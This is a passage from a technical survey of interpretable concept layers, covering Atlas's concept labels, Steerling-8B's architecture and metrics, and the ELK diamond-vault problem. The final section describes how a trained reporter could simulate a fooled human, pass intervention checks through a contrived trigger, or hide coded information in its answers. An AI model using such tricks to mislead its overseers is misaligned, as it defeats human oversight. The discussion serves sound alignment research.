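3. Among the features active in those regions, add the one with the highest score ‖c_jᵀR‖/‖c_j‖, where c_j lists feature *j*'s activations over all inputs.
4. Retrain the small model, and stop when it is close enough to the teacher or no longer improves.

On one set of photographs, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws. For sorting news articles by topic, about 94 features gave 90.4 per cent accuracy, the same as a linear classifier with 31,477 features. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 features gave 76.0 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent for 25,893. The model needed 135 features to reach 90 per cent of its final accuracy on skin lesions, but 27 or fewer on three easier sets of photographs.

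Careful naming is more practical when the list of features is short. For pictures, an automated system can edit an image to test whether a feature follows colour or shape, which would take too much work for a whole dictionary of features. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, but leave that to future work. For the two text tasks, they had one language model describe each feature and a second predict the feature's activity from that description alone. The predictions correlated with the real activity at about 0.5, so the descriptions captured only part of what the features respond to. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), in which a language model names clusters of another model's activity, calls such names "hypotheses for inspection".

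AnyBottle also inherits its teacher's mistakes, because its selection favours features that reproduce any misleading cue the teacher relies on. It can select only concepts that are in the dictionary. A general-purpose language model poses a further problem because it has no single task that could determine which concepts to keep.

### Atlas

Atlas is the largest attempt to choose concepts for such a model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built it at the company Guide Labs and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Atlas derives its list of concepts from the kind of text the model will train on. It supplied the labels for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

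| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Sample web pages, academic text, mathematics, code and question-answer pairs | 6.6 million documents |
| Split them into chunks | 44 million chunks |
| Tag each chunk | About 500 million tags, 14 million of them different |
| Group similar tags | 80,000 clusters |
| Discard incoherent clusters | About 63,000 clusters |
| Name the clusters and merge near-duplicates | 33,732 concepts |
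| Label the whole training corpus | About 11 billion chunks |

A chunk is a run of whole sentences, usually about 150 tokens long, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, covering its subject, purpose and tone. The tags for one passage about *Pokémon* characters on a fishing trip included "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques". Madsen and colleagues preferred too many tags to too few, because later steps can merge duplicates but cannot restore a missing idea. They chose Mistral mainly because it kept to the required format, since a failure rate of 1 per cent would have spoiled about 440,000 of the 44 million chunks.

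A separate model turned each tag into a vector, so that "missing dog" and "missing pet" ended up close together and fell into the same cluster. Madsen and colleagues tried between 100 and 100,000 clusters and stopped at 80,000, where coherence had levelled off. Mistral rated each cluster's coherence using tags from its centre, from its edge and at random. It then gave each surviving cluster a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description. The researchers linked concepts with very similar descriptions and had a language model write one entry for each linked group. About 33,606 of the final labels are content concepts produced this way. The researchers listed the rest in advance: roughly 80 tones, 38 demographic references and 8 categories relevant to alignment.

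To see what the list covers, they sorted its concepts by the Library of Congress book classification. Science accounts for 38 per cent of the concepts, technology and social sciences for 15 per cent each, and medicine for 8 per cent. These proportions reflect the sampled text, so a subject that is rare in the sample gets few concepts even if it matters a lot to users.

Tagging the whole corpus with Mistral would have been too slow, so Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller annotator with a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder. The annotator turns each chunk into a vector and compares it with a learned vector for each content concept. They over-represented rare concepts in its 2.3 million training chunks.

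### Labels that only say yes

The annotator's training labels are positive-only. A chunk counts as an example of a concept, such as "fishing techniques", if one of its tags belongs to that concept's cluster. If none does, the concept may be absent or Mistral may have left it out, and nobody checked which.

This makes precision, the share of predicted concepts that are correct, hard to measure. Suppose a chunk contains ten concepts, but only six are tagged. If an annotator predicts eight concepts, all correct, but only five of them are tagged, its measured precision is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent, when its true precision is 100 per cent. Another annotator that predicts the same five concepts and three wrong ones gets the same score.

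If the annotator were trained only on the recorded labels, which are all positive, it could minimise its loss by answering yes to everything. Madsen and colleagues therefore add a loss for positive and unlabelled data. In its usual form, such a loss treats unlabelled examples as negative, then subtracts the share of the penalty expected from those that are actually positive. Calculating that share requires an estimate of how common each concept is, which positive-only labels do not provide.

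Mistral rated the quality of predicted concepts from 1 to 5. A score of 2 counts as a success, although the instructions define it as "weakly present/tangentially related". The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the annotator's predictions on new chunks 2.94. The last figure matters most because the annotator labelled the training corpus. It means that a typical label is only moderately related to its text. Mistral had also written the tags, rated the clusters and named the concepts, so it was partly judging its own work. However, people who rated tags and concepts on samples of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's. The ratings cover only concepts that the system assigned, not those it missed.

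Checked negatives would help with that. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model marks each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and all other images count as "not annotated" for that concept. For Atlas, the same number of checks per concept would total about 34 million. That seems feasible, since Mistral had already rated 21.3 million pairs of tags and chunks.

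### What people made of the names

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues also ran a study with people. For each concept *c*, they listed the words *w* that are unusually common in its chunks, ranked by

$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "lure" makes up 0.2 per cent of the words in chunks about fishing and 0.001 per cent of all words, its lift is 200.

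In the first phase, nine annotators saw only the word lists for 100 concepts, drawn evenly from ten subject groups. They named each list and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. They judged that the words did so in 55 per cent of the 303 responses, were borderline in 27 per cent and did not in 17 per cent.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

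| Name | Average fit, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas's name | 3.98 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar vector | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in the classification | 2.08 |

The comparison seems fair to the human names, since people wrote them from the same word lists, whereas Mistral had named the concepts from tags. However, some concepts were technical, and the annotators may not have had the expertise to name them well. The study covered only 34 of the 33,732 concepts, so it supports the naming method in general but does not establish that any particular name is accurate. Because it drew equally from each group of subjects, the 55 per cent also does not estimate the share of recognisable concepts in the whole library, where science is much more common.

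The study tests whether names fit lists of words. It could not test whether the language model's variables fit their names, because Atlas produced the names and labels before that model existed. "Fishing" might suit its word list perfectly while the variable trained under that name responds to any text about lakes. Testing for this requires measuring the variable's response to passages about fishing and to passages about lakes where nobody fishes.

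### Topics and styles

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a unit of meaning that an expert could recognise in a piece of text. Their examples include "Mediterranean cuisine", "ranked-choice ballot counting" and sarcasm. Most of the labels therefore describe what a passage is about or how it is written, rather than what is true in the situation it describes. A report that a ballot count was correct and a report that it was rigged would probably both get the label "ranked-choice ballot counting".

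A later dataset from Guide Labs has the same kind of labels. In *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, Monson (2026) labels 95 million chunks of educational web text with 16,790 concepts from an improved version of the pipeline. The labels cover each chunk's content, tone, purpose and key entities. An entity label can record that a passage mentions a particular door, but a variable trained on that label would not have to distinguish "the door is open" from "the door is closed".

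## Concept layers in language models

Labels like those from Atlas are useful only if a language model has variables to attach them to. The obvious place for these variables is a concept layer between the body of the network and its output, as in a concept bottleneck model. A short list of concepts can be enough for a classifier, which has only a few possible answers. But a language model selects every token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and the topic of a passage does little to determine which one comes next. Designers of concept layers for text have therefore let unnamed variables carry information alongside the named ones.

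### From sorting text to writing it

In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues built concept bottleneck language models using concepts they defined with ChatGPT. Their data sets included SST2 and Yelp Polarity, for classifying reviews as positive or negative, and AGNews, for classifying news stories as world affairs, sport, business or technology. Madsen and colleagues consider the labels in such concept sets good but far too narrow for training a model on web pages, code and mathematics.

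A model that generates data also has to produce the details that nobody labelled. The concept bottleneck generative models that Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and co-workers introduced in 2024 represent these details with a second set of variables, which have no labels. An extra loss pushes the vectors of these variables to be perpendicular to those of the named concepts, so that the two sets hold different information. Later systems applied the approach to protein sequences and single-cell data.

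Ismail is also a co-founder of Guide Labs, whose Steerling-8B uses the same idea in a general language model. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an early account of the design, describes a layer that computes each prediction from named and unnamed concepts alone. The finished model adds a third part, a residual, which captures whatever the concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because training without it reduced the model's capability too much.

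### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, an algorithm hides a random share of the tokens in each text, and the model learns to restore them. The model generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in each block in any order. Each block can depend on earlier blocks but not on later ones. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because concepts usually span several tokens, which the model can produce together. The design also gives them a meaningful way to estimate how much an input token matters, by comparing it with the placeholder for hidden tokens, which appears throughout training.

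At each position, the body of the network produces a hidden state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would multiply *h* by W_y, the unembedding of token *y*, to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first uses *h* to compute an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 "known" concepts, which come from Atlas, and for about 101,000 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels. Every concept also has a learned vector, K_i if it is known and U_j if it is unknown. The layer adds these vectors up, weighted by their activations, and calls the rest of *h* the residual:

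$$\hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$$

The score of token *y* then splits into three terms:

$$\ell_y=W_y^\top\hat k+W_y^\top\hat u+W_y^\top\varepsilon$$

The named term splits further into one contribution per concept, $k_i\,K_i^\top W_y$. If "fishing techniques" has an activation of 0.9, and the dot product of its vector and the vector for "lure" is 2, the concept adds 1.8 to the score of "lure". A person can rank the concepts by their contributions to a token's score, or sum the contributions over a passage.

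The three parts always add up exactly to *h* because the residual is defined as whatever remains of *h* after the other two. The split would be just as exact with random vectors in place of K_i and U_j, or with a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of an ordinary language model, if its reconstruction error were kept as a further term. Exactness therefore doesn't make the named part meaningful, and any meaning it has must come from training.

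The unknown concepts also overlap, because the designers build all 101,000 of their vectors from 256 shared directions to save parameters. Many different combinations of activations therefore give the same sum û, so a high activation for one unknown concept need not identify anything in particular.

### Four losses and teacher forcing

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The language loss is the average of −log *p* over the hidden tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token.

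The concept loss uses Atlas's labels, which record that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text but not where. It combines the activations of concept *c* at the chunk's hidden tokens into a single probability,

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t\left(1-k_{c,t}\right)$$

and compares this with the label. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 0.64. A hundred tokens with activations of 0.01 give 0.63, so the loss hardly distinguishes a concept that is active at particular words from one that is faintly active everywhere. The formula also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, although Atlas's labels are positive-only. If the annotator often misses a concept, training pushes its variable towards zero on true examples.

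The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the unknown part, û, and $h-\hat k^{\text{GT}}$, where $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ is the sum of the vectors of the labelled concepts. It trains û to match the part of $h$ that the labelled concepts don't explain.

The independence loss discourages the unknown part from repeating the known part:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}=\frac{1}{d^2(M-1)}\left\|\Psi^\top\Phi\right\|_F^2$$

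The rows of Φ and Ψ are the known and unknown parts at *M* hidden positions, with their averages subtracted, and *d* is the length of *h*. The loss is zero when the two parts are uncorrelated, although they can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. The loss also depends on the magnitudes of the vectors, so its values are hard to compare between models. For example, doubling both parts multiplies it by 16 without changing any correlation.

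The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown side, so neither prevents leakage into the named variables. The language loss can encourage leakage, because extra information in an activation may help predict the next word. Madsen and colleagues counter this with teacher forcing. With some probability, training replaces the known part with $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$, so the output layer receives the labels instead of the predicted activations. The probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 during pretraining. This resembles the independent training that Koh and colleagues used for their bottlenecks, but applied to only some of the steps. A similar schedule replaces the unknown part's prediction with its target.

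### What the layer costs

The concept layer contains most of the parameters in a very small model but only a small share of them in a large one. Madsen and colleagues state the last share below, and the others are calculated from their parameter counts.

| Parameters in the body of the network | Concept layer's share of the total |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% |
| 85 million | 55% |
| 400 million | 26% |
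| 1.5 billion | 12% |
| 5 billion | 5% |
| Steerling-8B | 4% |

The layer's share falls because, for a fixed list of concepts, the layer grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the body grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of known concepts. Each one needs 4,096 weights to detect it and another 4,096 to write it into the output, so a million would add about 8.2 billion parameters to a model of this width.

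To find out whether the layer makes models worse at predicting text, they trained four families: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. They fitted the loss of each family with a standard formula,

$$\text{loss}=\mathcal{L}_\infty+a\,P^{-\alpha}+b\,D^{-\beta}$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The fit to small diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. A straight line on logarithmic axes predicted about 2.25. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer has a small, fixed cost that does not grow with scale.

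That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for the small concept models run from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B used about 246 times the largest of these budgets. The remaining loss $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ for the diffusion models with concepts has a 90 per cent interval from about 0.14 to 2.47. In both kinds of model, its best estimate is lower with the concept layer than without it. Taken literally, these estimates imply that interpretable models would eventually predict text better than ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues offer a more likely explanation for the steep curves, that the huge concept list handicaps the smallest models. If so, the small models are a poor guide to how the layer affects prediction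 in large ones. Training a model like Steerling-8B on the same data without the layer would measure that effect directly.

They compare their model at 8 billion parameters with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores in per cent on two sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
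| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model is about 6 points below the average of the other six, which fits the claim that it comes within roughly 10 per cent of them. It is nearly 16 points below the best. After instruction tuning, it trails LLaDA, also a diffusion model, by 21 points. These gaps reflect the combined effects of the concept layer, less compute and different data, so they do not show how much the layer alone lowers the scores.

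### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues also tracked four measures across the small models and used the results to predict the same measures for Steerling-8B. The first two are the concept loss and the independence loss on held-out text. The third, concept contribution, is the share of the scores that comes from known and unknown concepts together. The fourth is known concept alignment, in which a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most fit the concept's name.

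| Measure | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four measures improved with compute in the small models, and Madsen and colleagues write that models become easier to understand as they grow. But the fits are loose. Compute alone explained 49 to 75 per cent of the variation, and size and data together explained 62 to 94 per cent. For the independence loss, the 90 per cent interval for the value at unlimited compute runs from 0 to about 3.7, which covers every value in the table.

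Madsen and colleagues stress that the independence loss was better than predicted, which is true of the prediction from compute. But the loss was about two and a half times the 0.62 predicted from size and data, a method that fitted the small models much better. Earlier experiments by Ismail and colleagues with three model sizes also showed more modest gains. The independence loss improved with size, but the models detected concepts about equally well at every size.

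Increasing model size mainly lowered the concept and independence losses, while adding training data mainly improved alignment, so no single split of a compute budget between size and data is best for all four measures.

### What went wrong in pretraining

Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 processors. Madsen and colleagues later found problems with it, including two that had little to do with concepts. First, the average share of hidden tokens rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the run. This eventually left the network too little text to work from, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Second, the data contained too little mathematics and code.

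The other two problems concerned the concept layer. In the last third of the run, the known and unknown parts became entangled, and the independence loss rose to a peak of around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the heavy masking together with the decline in teacher forcing, which made the output layer depend more on predicted concepts. The effect had not appeared in their small trial runs.

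Steering also worked poorly. Madsen and colleagues steered towards a concept by adding its vector to the network's hidden states at every position still to be filled, from a chosen layer onwards. They tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for writing quality. They combined the two average scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low.

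| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept's name and description in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did but damaged the text, so prompting was better overall. For roughly a third of the concepts, the activation stayed near zero at every steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both failures to the network never having received steering additions in training.

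The silent concepts point to a weakness in the design. The weights that detect "fishing techniques" in a hidden state are separate from the vector that the concept adds to the output, and none of the four losses requires them to agree. Steering the network with that vector can therefore fail to activate the concept's detector, so the activation and the vector may represent different things under the same name.

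Suppressing a concept has a complication of its own. Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" lowers the scores of publishing words, but it raises the scores of words that happen to point the opposite way, including "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only the positive contributions:

$$\ell_v \;\to\; \ell_v - s\cdot\max\left(0,\,W_v^\top e_c\right)$$

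Here e_c is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, and *s* sets the strength.

### Repairs in mid-training

A further run on 150 billion tokens addressed all four problems. It hid a uniformly random share of the tokens instead of a rising share, and used more mathematics and code. The MMLU score rose from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent.

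The changes to the concept layer made the model depend on its own concept predictions. Teacher forcing fell to zero. Only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones now enter the sum, so a person has at most 160 contributions to look at. Training randomly switches off 30 per cent of the residual, up from 10, to make the network rely on it less. The independence loss gained a second term that penalises correlation between the residual and the known part. The loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55 but rose to 2.86 in instruction tuning, above its highest level in pretraining. Madsen and colleagues suggest that answers may express different concepts from their questions, which could make concepts harder to predict.

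To improve steering, the researchers added four short training phases on 400 million tokens of text with concept labels for individual tokens. During these phases, the algorithm adds a concept's vector at the tokens that express the concept. One loss trains the model to raise the concept's own activation there, which links the detector to the vector. Another trains it to give more probability to words typical of the concept.

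In a trial on 10 billion tokens, the harmonic mean was 1.088 without the steering phases and 1.189 with them, and benchmark scores hardly changed. The pretrained model had scored 1.020, so some of the improvement came from the other changes. The final model reached 1.148, slightly below the 1.156 for prompting, although that figure comes from the pretrained model. Madsen and colleagues also calculated the harmonic mean for each continuation separately and then averaged the results, which gave 0.963. Averaging first gives a higher figure because a continuation that expresses the concept in broken prose and a fluent one that is off the subject can together produce a respectable score, even though both failed.

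Madsen and colleagues point out that none of the original losses trains a concept's vector to promote words that fit its name. The alignment rating of 3.73 after pretraining was therefore independent evidence that the names fit. The rating of 3.77 after the steering phases is not, because those phases train for something very close to promoting words that fit the name.

### How much the named concepts explain

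A concept contribution of 0.876 is easy to read as a claim that human concepts explain 88 per cent of the model's predictions. If *A*, *B* and *R* are the known, unknown and residual terms of a predicted token's score, the measure is

$$\frac{|A|+|B|}{|A|+|B|+|R|}$$

The numerator includes $|B|$, the term for the unknown concepts, which have no human labels. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to reproduce whatever the labels don't capture, so that part could be large even if the named part contributed almost nothing. The average of 0.876 is therefore only an upper limit on the named share. Leaving $|B|$ out of the numerator would give the named share.

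Because the formula uses absolute values, it can also hide cancellation. Suppose the known part adds 6 to a token's score, the unknown part subtracts 5, and the residual adds 1. The score is 2, and half of it comes from the residual, but the concept contribution is 11/12, or 0.92.

The named part is probably not the main factor in choosing words, because its labels apply to whole chunks. $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ is the same at every position in a chunk, so in training with teacher forcing it raises the scores of fishing words equally throughout a passage on fishing. It cannot indicate whether the next word should be "lure" or "the". When the model uses its own predictions, the activations can vary from token to token. Some of that variation may correctly locate the concept, but some may be leakage. If the named part turned out to predict exact words well, it would be unclear how it had learned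 to do so from topic labels.

The concept loss of 0.002 is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. Madsen and colleagues' counts for Atlas imply about 4.2 labels per chunk in one sample and 8.3 in another. A predictor that ignores the text and gives every concept the same probability, p = 8.3/33,732, has an average loss of

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\approx 0.0023$$

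With 4.2 labels per chunk, the result is 0.0012. Knowing how common each concept is would lower these figures further. If Steerling-8B's validation text has a similar number of labels, its concept loss does not show that the model detects concepts better than guessing without reading the text.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), provides better evidence. It reports an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting known concepts on held-out text. How good that is depends on how it was calculated. If the calculation pools all the concepts, a predictor that used only each concept's frequency would also score well above 50 per cent. If it compares the concepts within each chunk of text, a concept that applies ranks on average behind about 1,280 that do not, although a few very low rankings could account for much of that. Reporting the AUC separately for each concept would remove the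 advantage of using frequencies.

Guide Labs also tried deleting the residual from the trained model, which had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the contribution score, because without the residual the parts no longer add up to *h* automatically. Guide Labs had decided to keep the residual for the sake of capability after training smaller models without one, but a network may need a residual while it learns and depend on it less afterwards. Deleting the unknown part as well would show how well the model performs with only the named concepts.

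### Whether the concepts cause the output

The concept layer splits only the last hidden state and does not show how the network computed it. If the model correctly continues "17 × 24 =" with 408, it may have worked out the product many layers earlier. The concept layer could then show a large contribution from "multiplication", but that would fit a wrong answer equally well. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say their guarantee covers particular questions of attribution, not every part of the network.

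A more general objection to training a model on explanations is that an explanation can look right but be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. The detector for "fishing techniques" is trained on labels, so it will learn to respond to text about fishing whether or not the network uses that concept to choose its words.

Madsen and colleagues reply that the architecture puts the concepts on the path to the output. Raising a known concept's activation by Δ while keeping the other parts fixed changes the score of token *y* by exactly $\Delta\,K_i^\top W_y$, which can be calculated in advance. A probe attached to a finished network does not affect the network's output.

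The reply is correct about edits, but it does not settle what happens when nobody edits anything. The three parts then add up to *h* whatever the detector's output. If the detector had missed the fishing in a passage, the unknown part and the residual would together have made up the exact difference, and the model would have written the same text. Training does put some pressure on the network to make its hidden states easy to describe with concepts, because it sometimes removes the residual or replaces the known part with the labels. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how strongly the finished network relies on the named concepts.

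A useful control would be a second model trained with the labels shuffled between chunks, so that the names mean nothing. This model might do as well on concept contribution and the independence loss, because neither depends on the names. A measure can support the claim that the variables follow human concepts only if the properly trained model does clearly better on it than the control. Edits also need finer tests than the steering benchmark, using neighbouring topics such as fishing and lakes. Guide Labs built the model and ran all of these evaluations itself, but it has released the base model's weights and code, so other researchers can carry out the edits and deletions without training a model. The shuffled control would need a new training run, though a small model might be enough.

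## What human labels cannot teach a named variable

Someone who reads a passage can tell whether a "fishing" variable should be high. Other concepts apply in situations that people cannot judge, where labels are wrong or missing. A variable for such a concept can match every correct label people can give and still track something other than the concept.

### A variable for "the diamond is there"

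Christiano and colleagues devised their guarded vault example to illustrate this problem. A predictor forecasts the camera footage, and people want to read from its internal activity whether the diamond will still be there. They add a variable named "the diamond is there" and train it on cases that people labeled by watching the footage.

Two very different variables fit this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own information about the diamond into a yes or no. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people.

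| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes it | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes, or none |

Suppose people label 10,000 cases and the camera fools them in 100. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator only 9,900, so training selects the simulator. The simulator would also score higher on a test set labelled by the same people. If people leave out every doubtful case and make no mistakes in the rest, both variables have the same loss, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them. A few correct labels can expose many shortcuts, but nobody can supply the labels that would expose this one.

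### The premises and the objections to them

The argument assumes that the predictor has information about the theft. If it correctly forecasts that the fake picture will later tear and reveal an empty pedestal, some part of its computation must depend on the theft. A network might forecast other footage without any internal trace of the diamond, but if nothing in it depends on the theft, no variable could indicate the theft and better labels would not help.

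Another premise is that misleading footage will come up often enough to matter. More cameras would make it rarer, but the vault's control system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people, so it may well select a plan that produces misleading footage. This premise depends on how people use the variable. It is much weaker for a network that sorts bird photographs, because nothing is searching for pictures that would fool an expert.

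The argument also holds only if nobody can label the misleading cases correctly. But a trusted person could stage a theft, try to fool the observers, and then supply the true label. Christiano and colleagues agree that this would rule out a variable that simulates an ordinary observer. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, an observer who thinks of only a few will miss a theft that exploits one of the others. But a variable that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, would still match every label. It would fail only on tricks that no person could have staged, such as one that relies on an unknown property of transistors. People with AI assistants could stage harder cases, but a variable that simulates those people would still match every label and fail on tricks they cannot understand.

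Another option is to train in a simulated vault, where the truth is known. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 outside proposals, objects that a wide range of realistic simulations would be very hard to build. Also, a variable that translates correctly in simulation might not do so in the real world.

Finally, the argument holds only if nothing besides the labels makes training favour direct translation. A suitable inductive bias could do so, and many of the proposals try to add one. The table gives four examples, with replies from Christiano and colleagues and from the Alignment Research Center.

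| Preference added to training | Why it might help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple variables | Translation does not require a full model of human reasoning | Translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, but a model of human reasoning does not |
| Variables that need little computation | Translation can reuse what the predictor has already inferred | The training cases may require little inference from a person |
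| Variables that depend on early steps of the prediction | The theft comes before the footage that reveals it | It may be clear that nobody will notice a theft before it is clear whether there will be one |
| Variables that change little when the world changes little | A person's conclusion flips once the fake picture goes up between two camera frames | A small change in the predictor's activity can mean a large change in the world |

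One proposal uses a form of concept intervention. It makes the smallest change to the predictor's activity that switches "the diamond is there" to no, reruns the later computation, and has people check whether the answers to other questions still make sense. The Alignment Research Center describes a variable that would pass this test. It monitors one spot in the activity and treats any tampering there as a coded instruction, such as "answer as if the diamond were gone". It then simulates a person answering on that assumption. Altering that spot is a smaller change than altering the predictor's whole representation of the theft, so the search would find it. Such a variable seems contrived, but its possibility means that sensible answers after an intervention don't prove that a variable matches its named concept.

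Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, and do not estimate how common such cases are. Their counterexamples therefore show that none of these preferences is guaranteed to work, but not that ordinary training would usually produce the human simulator. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that a solution for the worst case exists.

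### Forcing predictions through human concepts

Another proposal changes the architecture so that one part of the network uses the observations to answer questions in ordinary language, and a separate part predicts the rest of the footage from those answers alone. This is a concept bottleneck in which questions replace the fixed list of concepts.

The claimed advantage is that wrong answers make the predictions worse. If the answers say the diamond is still on its pedestal when it has been secretly stolen, the second part cannot predict that the fake picture will tear and show an empty room. Human simulation would therefore lead to bad predictions wherever a good one needs more understanding than a person has, and training would favour direct translation.

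One reply is that the network will predict worse in any case, because the answers cannot convey something that affects the footage but cannot be described in human terms. Strict bottlenecks with short concept lists lose accuracy for this reason, and Steerling-8B's designers kept an unnamed channel to avoid a similar loss.

The other reply is that training will teach the network to encode the missing information in its answers. The Alignment Research Center points out that the wording of an answer can carry a code, and so can the answers to questions that people cannot check. The answers to twenty such yes-or-no questions can carry up to 20 bits, enough to distinguish over a million situations. Designers can make a code harder to use by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. But many different worlds are consistent with the same footage, and the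 choice among them can still carry information. For example, the network could encode information in its answers about what is happening on the far side of the moon. Designers can rule out that example by leaving out irrelevant questions. But where tampering is possible, the footage also does not settle whether the camera is showing what is really there, so the network might use the answer people care about as part of the code.

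A related proposal would let the predictor save computation by passing some of its work, described in human terms, to a model of human reasoning. This could allow another form of leakage, in which the description includes an imaginary computer in the corner of the vault whose output decides what happens next. The model of human reasoning would compute that output, which might be a calculation the predictor needs, and the description would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

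### Translating between two models of the world

The problem can be written compactly. Let *s* be a state of the world as people conceive it, *s*′ a state in the network's own model, and ω the observations. A person infers a distribution P(*s*|ω) and answers question *q* from it, while the network infers P′(*s*′|ω). With a translation *c* from the network's states to human ones, the two candidates are

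$$\text{direct translation: } \mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s'\mid\omega))\big), \qquad \text{human simulation: } \mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s\mid\omega)\big)$$

Human simulation also maps the network's states to human ones, but indirectly. It works out the footage that a state would produce, then infers what a person would believe from seeing it. A real diamond and a perfect picture of one produce the same footage, so human simulation maps both to "real diamond", whereas *c* distinguishes them. If *c* takes longer to specify than a model of human inference, a preference for simple solutions favours human simulation.

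Even the correct *c* loses information. Someone without the concept of bacteria has no state for "infected but not yet ill", so after translation Alice seems to fall sick at random. This loss may matter less than it appears, because things that people have no concept of usually affect them through consequences they do have concepts for, such as Alice's cough. A translated forecast would include those consequences if it extended far enough ahead.

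*Translating between Latent Spaces* gives a small example where translation succeeds. A row of ten cells contains a red circle that moves right and a pair of blue circles that bounce between the ends. One model of this world has three variables: the red position, the blue position and the blue direction. The other gives every cell one of six states, depending on which circles it contains and which way any blue one is moving. Blue direction is a single variable in the first model, but in the second one has to find an occupied cell and look it up. If M₁ and M₂ are the functions from observations to the two models' states, and f₁ reads blue direction from the first model, then the matching function for the second is

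$$f_2(z) = f_1\big(M_1(M_2^{-1}(z))\big)$$

This works if each state *z* of the second model corresponds to only one sequence of observations. The formula goes back from the state to the observations and then applies the first model to them, which is the detour. This is harmless in the row of cells because the first model interprets every observation correctly. If the first model is a person and the footage fools them, the same formula produces the human simulator.

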